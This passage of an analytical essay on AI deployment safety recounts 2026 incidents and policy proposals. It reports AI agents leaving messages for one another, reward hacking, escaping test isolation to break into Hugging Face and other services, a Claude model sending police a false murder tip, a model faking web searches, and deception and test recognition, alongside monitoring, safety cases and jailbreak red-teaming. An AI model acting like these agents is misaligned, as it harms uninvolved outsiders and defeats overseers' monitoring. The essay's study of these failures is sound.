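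The episode supports two of the claims behind that policy. Use revealed failures that testing had missed, and the lessons made the model safer. But the users were OpenAI's own employees, working under supervision, so the episode is evidence for trying a model on a few informed people first, not for offering it to the public at that stage. Society had no chance to adapt to the model because the public did not have access to it. The GitHub case, OpenAI's most detailed example, happened during an internal evaluation rather than everyday work, which suggests that longer and more realistic tests could also have found some of these failures.

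The failure also had effects outside OpenAI. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company had entered in the contest. The post did no harm because it contained a useful idea, but if it had contained private data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

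### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on the day its investigators linked its models to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The break-in began during a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI gave its models 898 tasks. Each task required an agent to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public by the time of the disclosure.

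The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents searched for answers on the systems of companies unconnected to the test. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that starts two months before the break-in:

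| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal OpenAI service |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident, and later rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again |
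| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack outside systems, mainly Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face detected the activity first, stopped it and announced it three days before OpenAI's alert. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages, although another team had seen them more than a month earlier. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted the tests, but did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating to find new ones. Unread messages also slowed the response to the Morris worm, but the people fighting it were spread across several universities, whereas OpenAI's teams worked for one company.

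The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used four accounts on four other services. At Modal, a cloud company, they took over an application that a customer had left exposed. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service, and none of those harmed outside OpenAI were involved in the test.

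Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself against the attack. The models refused much of the work because safeguards meant to stop attackers flagged it as hacking, so the company switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for details that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI, published an independent report the same day.

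OpenAI's first disclosure annoyed some security specialists. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker turned defender, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* He also pointed out that the law is unclear, because hacking is a crime when someone does it knowingly. Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's machines, whereas nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face.

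### Why the lesson did not carry over

OpenAI had protections that would probably have caught the agents, but it had not applied them to this test. It switched some off on purpose, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to. That was a good reason to remove refusals but not to stop monitoring, and OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

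ChatGPT's customers had better protection from OpenAI's models than Hugging Face did. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and its staff's use of models, which it considered the riskiest work. It had also misjudged where to look for problems with GPT-3.

This complicates the claim that lessons from one system make the next one safer. OpenAI had already paused its long-running model for getting past restrictions, and had restored it under a new monitoring system several weeks before 20 July. Then another model, in a part of the company that wasn't using that system, did something much worse. The two cases fit the assumption of continuous progress very closely, since the models came from the same developer in the same few months and behaved in similar ways. OpenAI still didn't apply the lesson where it was needed, because nobody had made it a rule for every kind of work.

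### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the work resume one job at a time. It also encrypted the research model behind the break-in and cut off researchers' access to it. The two-week training pause followed, and the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, more than a month after the break-in.

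OpenAI now monitors every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimated that this takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they should pause the work. This is in a sense a structural change, because the rule applies to whole categories of work and does not depend on someone remembering what happened in July.

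According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, and pointed to its separate findings about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was cooler, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or paused some work but neither was stopping. Both descriptions are accurate. A two-week pause is short, but holding back the largest run with no end date is a bigger setback for a company in a race.

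Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios on 10 August that researchers inside the laboratories had found the problem more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI's timeline, published two weeks later, supported his account of how long it had lasted. OpenAI's review also showed that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had rewarded them.

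### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in the laboratory

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had already released GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It was also more prone to deception than earlier models, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

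In this case OpenAI learned of a problem and acted on it before anyone outside the company could be hurt. In April 2025 it had let good user ratings override its testers' unease about GPT-4o. This time it held back a model that did its job better because the model scored worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a system behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI had twice seen a model's persistence lead to unauthorised action that summer, so it probably knew what to look for. If so, it applied lessons from one model to the next, and those lessons came from laboratory failures rather than public use.

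Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, called for independent oversight in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within its authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the company had an interest in appearing responsible, though that does not invalidate the test results.

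OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause, and that developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. His warning applies to Astra because two months is enough time to train a model to pass the tests its predecessor failed. Baronchelli added that tests of one agent cannot always predict how a group will behave, and a group of agents caused the damage at Hugging Face.

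### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

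The search missed some runs. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious.

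The low rate of four cases in 481 million depends on how often a model had the chance to cause one. The AI Security Institute used to leave internet access on by default during its hacking tests. When it tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models, the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions across Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It no longer leaves internet access on by default. Meta had a case in August, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, also attributes it to a testing company's faulty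 setup.

On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on data that required payment or permission, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, the model had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, and OpenAI had found the same fault in its own models.

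The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic was already selling. In an automated test on 18 July, it had to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and sending anything destructive, but did not mention forms. In its tip, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

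The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the department called the company's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

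The developers took much longer to notice these failures than OpenAI had taken to notice the flattery in ChatGPT, when hundreds of millions of users were looking at it:

| Failure in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer understood or reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents begin leaving one another messages | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | from 9 July | 20 July | 11 days |
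| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | about seven months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false murder tip | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |

A laboratory produces far more test transcripts than its staff can read, and until July 2026 the companies mostly did not search them for harm to outsiders. In August, when the false tip had been in the police department's records for a month, Anthropic was saying, according to Axios, that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

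According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Disconnecting the tests is a surer protection than monitoring them, but it makes them less like real use, and that likeness was the reason for connecting them.

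### Harm to people who were never offered the system

Developers now learn from failures that happen before any customer uses a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. Internal deployment has advantages for learning because the users are few and know what they are testing, and one company can stop the model at once. OpenAI's long-running model shows how well this can work when someone is monitoring it.

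But the early stages of deployment are no longer as safe for outsiders as they were. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, the unreleased model could not harm outsiders because it only produced text on OpenAI's computers. A model that can act through a network can hurt people at any point after its developer connects it or fails to disconnect it. People worried about ChatGPT can decline to use it, but Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no such choice and no reason to expect the risk.

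These cases complicate the critics' position as well as OpenAI's. Mizrahi and others want companies to test AI systems before releasing them, but most of the serious harm here happened during such tests. Requiring safety cases or waiting periods before release would not have protected Hugging Face unless the requirements also covered the tests. A safeguards-first policy has to begin when a developer first gives a capable model tools and a possible way to reach outside systems.

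It would also need someone other than the developer to find out when things go wrong. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, but the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had sent them a tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their spam.

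## Learning before release: simulated use, safety cases and waiting periods

A company can prove an AI system safe before release only if it can learn enough about the system beforehand. OpenAI has long doubted that this is possible, and in 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it concluded that its tests would not catch everything. A year later, its researchers described a way to test an unreleased model on real conversations without sending its responses to customers.

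### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method, called Deployment Simulation, on 16 June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave the details a month later. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model. It includes only users who let it learn from their data, and software removes identifying details. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
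2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, which no user sees.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not met before.
4. OpenAI adds any that matter to its list, and a grading model with fixed instructions counts how often each kind on the list occurs. That rate is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same count on real conversations to check the forecast.

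Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The one significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during that period was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. When they later simulated that release, the auditor found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it beforehand. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it was there.

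### What the 92% measures

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", but the figure covers less than this wording suggests.

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of tools. For each, the researchers asked whether a new model would do it more or less often than the previous one. The 92% is the share of correct answers, counting only behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also leaves out misaligned actions such as deception, because OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, doesn't forecast them. That test got 54% right, barely better than chance. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

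Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much, so 92% is not the chance that any given forecast is correct. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried the simplest forecast, that every behaviour would stay as common as before. The simulation came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour and was no more accurate overall, largely because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. Among the 11 kinds that changed substantially, the simulation came closer for eight. The method is therefore most useful for warning of large changes.

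Forecasts of the exact rate were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, the simulation might predict 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2. The researchers blamed most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and ChatGPT's live system, and said they had since corrected the main difference. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but after the model's release and with a method they had updated in the meantime.

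A model is much less likely to recognise the simulation as a test than a conventional test. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled nearly all the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

### What replay misses

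OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a serious failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a one in ten chance of including it. Yet if 800 million people each had one conversation in a week, about 80 of them would encounter it.

Old conversations also show only what people asked an old model to do. If a new model can run a shop's accounts, few earlier users will have asked for that, so their conversations are little help in predicting how it might go wrong. The simulation misses how attackers adapt, because it produces one reply and stops, whereas someone trying to get help with a crime reads the refusal and rewords the request. OpenAI therefore still relies on red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses.

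Long tasks are harder still, because an agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each use can change something. Letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had used a coding agent. When the second model had a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a judging model could not tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Without these resources, the judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones only 11.6% of the time.

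Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, screens its customer service agents in a similar way. Its simulations can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and have caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. But *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) explains that tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses in these simulations, so their side effects remain untested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July found routes onto the internet that OpenAI did not know it had left open. A simulated network built from past responses would probably not have contained those routes.

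Replaying past conversations with a new model also depends on earlier releases, which supply the conversations. The method therefore supports OpenAI's claim that lessons from one system help make the next one safer, as long as the next one is not very different, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI has to release each new model to everyone to learn how it behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI already had a vast number of conversations with GPT-4o, and replaying some of them with the update could have revealed its flattery if someone had told the grader to look for it.

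Outsiders can run a cruder version of this exercise. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data, and picked the better of two models 64% of the time. These forecasts are too inaccurate to base a release decision on, but they give a regulator some way to check a company's figures without seeing private logs.

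### A safety case, worked through

A forecast of misbehaviour doesn't settle how much misbehaviour is acceptable. A safety case is meant to address this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated use. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, noted that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still called the debate about safety cases for AI "nascent".

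Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer. Its AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument breaks one broad claim into smaller ones that people can check:

- The assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold.
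  - It can raise that risk only by helping novices along one known route.
  - If the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
    - Tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead.
    - That estimate is below the threshold.
    - If the risk starts rising towards the threshold, the developer will correct this within a month.
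  - The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

To estimate the risk, the developer pays a red team to get harmful answers out of the assistant and records how long this takes. It doesn't ban these testers for suspicious requests, because that would interrupt the test. A separate team measures how long a banned person needs to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results.

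The developer then works out how the delay affects would-be attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices a year each spend up to three months trying to build a damaging computer virus. One succeeds without the assistant, and five would succeed with an assistant that had no safeguards. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes two months, which leaves each novice one month of useful help, and on average 1.1 succeed. The assistant therefore adds 0.1 attacks a year, and if the threshold is 0.5, the developer may release it.

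Suppose someone posts a trick online for defeating the safeguards in a day. While the trick works, novices would succeed at a rate of nearly five a year, almost four more than without the assistant. If the developer fixes the safeguards within a month, the trick adds about a third of an attack, and the year's total of extra attacks stays under 0.5. If the fix takes two months, the total exceeds 0.5. The case for releasing the assistant therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer can fix its safeguards.

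Clymer and colleagues commit the developer to testing and updating its safeguards after release. The red team keeps attacking the assistant and watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. The developer pays people who report them, and buys them on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice. It retrains its filters and the assistant every 24 hours. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

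The outline lists its weak points as claims, so they are easy to find. The model has to behave in tests as it does in use, the red team has to be more skilled than real novices, and experts have to guess how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. The one-month limit is an arbitrary stand-in, as Clymer and colleagues admit, and is far too long if a single success would be a catastrophe.

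### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had rewarded cheating in the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

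The Chinese financial journalist 卜 described OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case for a training run covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. Someone else on the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

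Two of the rules address what went wrong in the summer. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a time limit, the affected training stops automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output. Otherwise, a model that generates data for its successor or grades it could pass on its faults even after the company has stopped using the older model.

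These rules apply safeguards first to the stage at which the Hugging Face incident began. Their main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines give auditors and the company's safety committee access to the documents, but the executives who decide have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Proposals to wait

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation to set this pace, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles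 also include giving evaluators the same access as employees and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

Under Amodei's proposed limit, a developer that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If every generation were strong enough to trigger the wait, the limit would allow at most four to six generations a year. The pace that OpenAI's rules treat as dangerous works out to about 13 a year.

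Unlike a rule about public release, the wait would apply inside the company. It would also last about as long as the two to three months OpenAI took to understand its agents' messages and Anthropic took to report the false murder tip. But for most of that time neither company was looking for the problem, so a waiting period would achieve little without the testers and evaluators in the rest of Amodei's plan.

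OpenAI's proposal of 30 November relies on thresholds instead of a fixed delay. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published the next day, developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold lies or what evidence developers would need to pass it.

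Thresholds require a common measure of capability. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival laboratories to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity early in a model's development, but it would be a poor guide to this year's incidents. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was dangerous largely because of its persistence and the missing safeguards, which perplexity does not measure.

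In September, OpenAI had asked for more conventional rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company also proposed that countries agree on how to classify and report AI incidents, including those that happen during tests (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). Because the proposal included incidents during tests, it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

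### Capture, blind spots and rivals

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the industry they are meant to control. An established company can pay for assessments and resident evaluators much more easily than a new competitor can. If the leading companies all wait equally long, they also keep their order, and Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing down.

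Karpf, however, thinks that regulation can improve what companies do, and objects to letting the industry police itself. His objection therefore concerns who writes and enforces the rules. A government agency with its own testers would answer much of it, and Amodei's plan does give the government the final power to block training. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against requirements that every developer must meet than against the waiting period, which would apply to companies that had just built a much stronger model, with Anthropic among the first to wait.

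Another objection is that no fixed set of tests can foresee every failure. No test list included calculator hacking until GPT-5.1 did it. A developer that has passed every required test may also become less watchful. OpenAI's policy paper on democratic governance proposes writing rules the way OpenAI releases models, starting with the safeguards people agree on now and strengthening them with experience. That is sensible for failures that society can survive. For other failures, a safety case at least makes the developer state its assumptions, so that critics can challenge them before an accident disproves them.

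Waiting has drawbacks too. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a delay would harm some patients, though nobody could tell which ones.

The hardest problem for a waiting period is a rival that does not wait. OpenAI argues that a laboratory holding back alone loses ground, and the competitor clause in its rules already allows for such rivals. A law could bind every company in the United States but not those elsewhere. According to Curi, American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September, but the subject was a dialogue for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security, well short of an agreement to slow down. If Brockman was right in August that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best, a developer that ignored the rule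 could close much of the gap during a single 90-day wait.

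## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI's comparison with the internet assumes that people notice failures, fix them and apply the lessons later. The table shows how far that happened in the eight cases, the eighth being testing before release.

| Case | Did people see the failure? | Was there a repair? | Did it reach everyone? | Could victims recover? | Who bore the harm? | Did the lesson carry over? |
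|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Within hours | Yes, in about a day | Most sites in two days, some after a month or more | Mostly, since they lost staff time | Sites that used the software | For passwords, not for buffer overflows |
| Windows worms | Before the attacks | Yes, before the attacks | No | Mostly | Users, and others on the same networks | Yes, within Microsoft |
| SQL injection and prompt injection | Early in both cases | For SQL injection only | No | Not from stolen data | Customers of the websites and companies | Slowly |
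| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Common misuse of GPT-3, little of GPT-2 | Partly, through bans and filters | For GPT-3 only | Mostly | People who received spam and abuse | Partly |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, but least by the users most at risk | Yes, by withdrawing it | Yes, in about a day | Not where someone died, if ChatGPT contributed | Vulnerable users and people around them | Yes, after six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, by testers | Yes, one flaw at a time | No | Yes, if the patch came before an attack | Users of unpatched software | Too early to tell |
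| Laboratory failures of 2026 | After 11 days to seven months | Yes, monitoring and disconnection | Within each company | Not from leaked data | Outsiders who had not chosen to use the models | Not at first |
| Testing before release | Common failures only | Yes, before release | Yes | No harm yet | Nobody, unless the tests miss something | If the next model resembles the last |

In the software cases, the learning process usually failed at the last step. Researchers found a flaw and the maker wrote a patch, but owners did not install it. Companies that run AI models on their own servers have almost eliminated this problem. OpenAI, for example, quickly withdrew its GPT-4o update.

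The AI cases broke down earlier in the loop. OpenAI's staff did not understand for ten weeks that its agents were cooperating, and nobody has found a complete repair for prompt injection. The repairs are also less certain, because training only makes a failure less likely, while a patch removes a flaw wherever someone installs it. A developer can release a retrained model to a billion people overnight, but some attacks will still succeed.

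Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, AI governance researchers, warned in a 2020 paper against applying conclusions about software disclosure to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can write and cheaply distribute a patch. Many harmful uses of AI exploit something nobody can patch, such as people's readiness to believe fluent text. GPT-2 fits their argument well, because the months of notice gave the public no patch to install. Mythos Preview fits it less well, because the harm comes through ordinary software flaws, and early notice helps people who can repair them.

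The people who made the decisions seldom bore the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. The same was true of Windows, whose licences generally excluded Microsoft's liability.

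Like the Windows worms, the attack on Hugging Face mostly put pressure on a company to act on a problem that someone already knew about. So when a company changes its practice after an accident, that is weak evidence that it needed the accident to learn what was wrong.

### Adding up the delays

A lesson can protect the next system only if the developer learns it in time. The time that a learning loop takes is the sum of its steps:

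T = time to notice + time to understand + time to repair + time to install

The developer has to compare T with G, the time until a stronger system arrives. If T is longer than G, at least one stronger system will arrive with the same weakness unless the developer delays that system.

OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May 2026. An internal team saw such messages in late May, about 14 days later. On 20 July, 55 days after that, the company understood that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It published its full technical report 37 days later, on 26 August. Treating that date as the end of the repair is generous, since the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Installing the new safeguards took little extra time because they applied to OpenAI's own systems, so it is counted as zero days. The total is about 106 days.

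The gap between stronger systems is harder to estimate. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is about one every 12 days, but it overstates the pace of improvement because companies also release cheaper versions that are no more capable. Anthropic took nine weeks to get from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, and OpenAI took about two months to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so 60 days is a reasonable estimate. The table shows how many stronger systems would arrive before the loop closed with a gap of 60 days, 28 days (the pace in OpenAI's example of dangerous acceleration) or 90 days (the longest wait that Amodei suggested).

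| Learning loop | T | If G is 28 days | If G is 60 days | If G is 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | 5 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI adds wider mental health tests after that update | 186 days | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI understands and contains its agents | 106 days | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, if staff had understood the first message in a day | 38 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows about GPT-4o describe the same failure. OpenAI undid the change in five days but took six months to turn the wider lesson into required tests for future models. GPT-5 was released in between, and its early version did poorly on test conversations about psychosis or mania, though OpenAI had picked hard ones. This delay is consistent with the calculation. A company that measures its response by how fast it withdraws a product will greatly overestimate how fast it learns.

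Noticing and understanding took 69 of the 106 days for the agents, so better monitoring would save far more time than faster engineering. With a one-day warning, OpenAI could have finished before the next model arrived at the current pace of releases, but not if a stronger model arrived every four weeks. A 90-day waiting period without better monitoring would also have been 16 days too short.

Prompt injection has no total repair time because nobody has finished fixing it. Goodside demonstrated the problem and Willison diagnosed it within a week of each other in 2022, and four years of new models have followed. By contrast, defenders removed the Morris worm from most sites in two days, and more than 12 years passed before Code Red. Most programmers and vendors did not use that time to learn about buffer overflows. A short feedback loop makes learning possible, but people also need a reason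 to act.

### Slowing down to learn

A developer can choose to lengthen G, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought OpenAI's own argument required it to do so. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he wrote that a company serious about gradual release would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and then release the next. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

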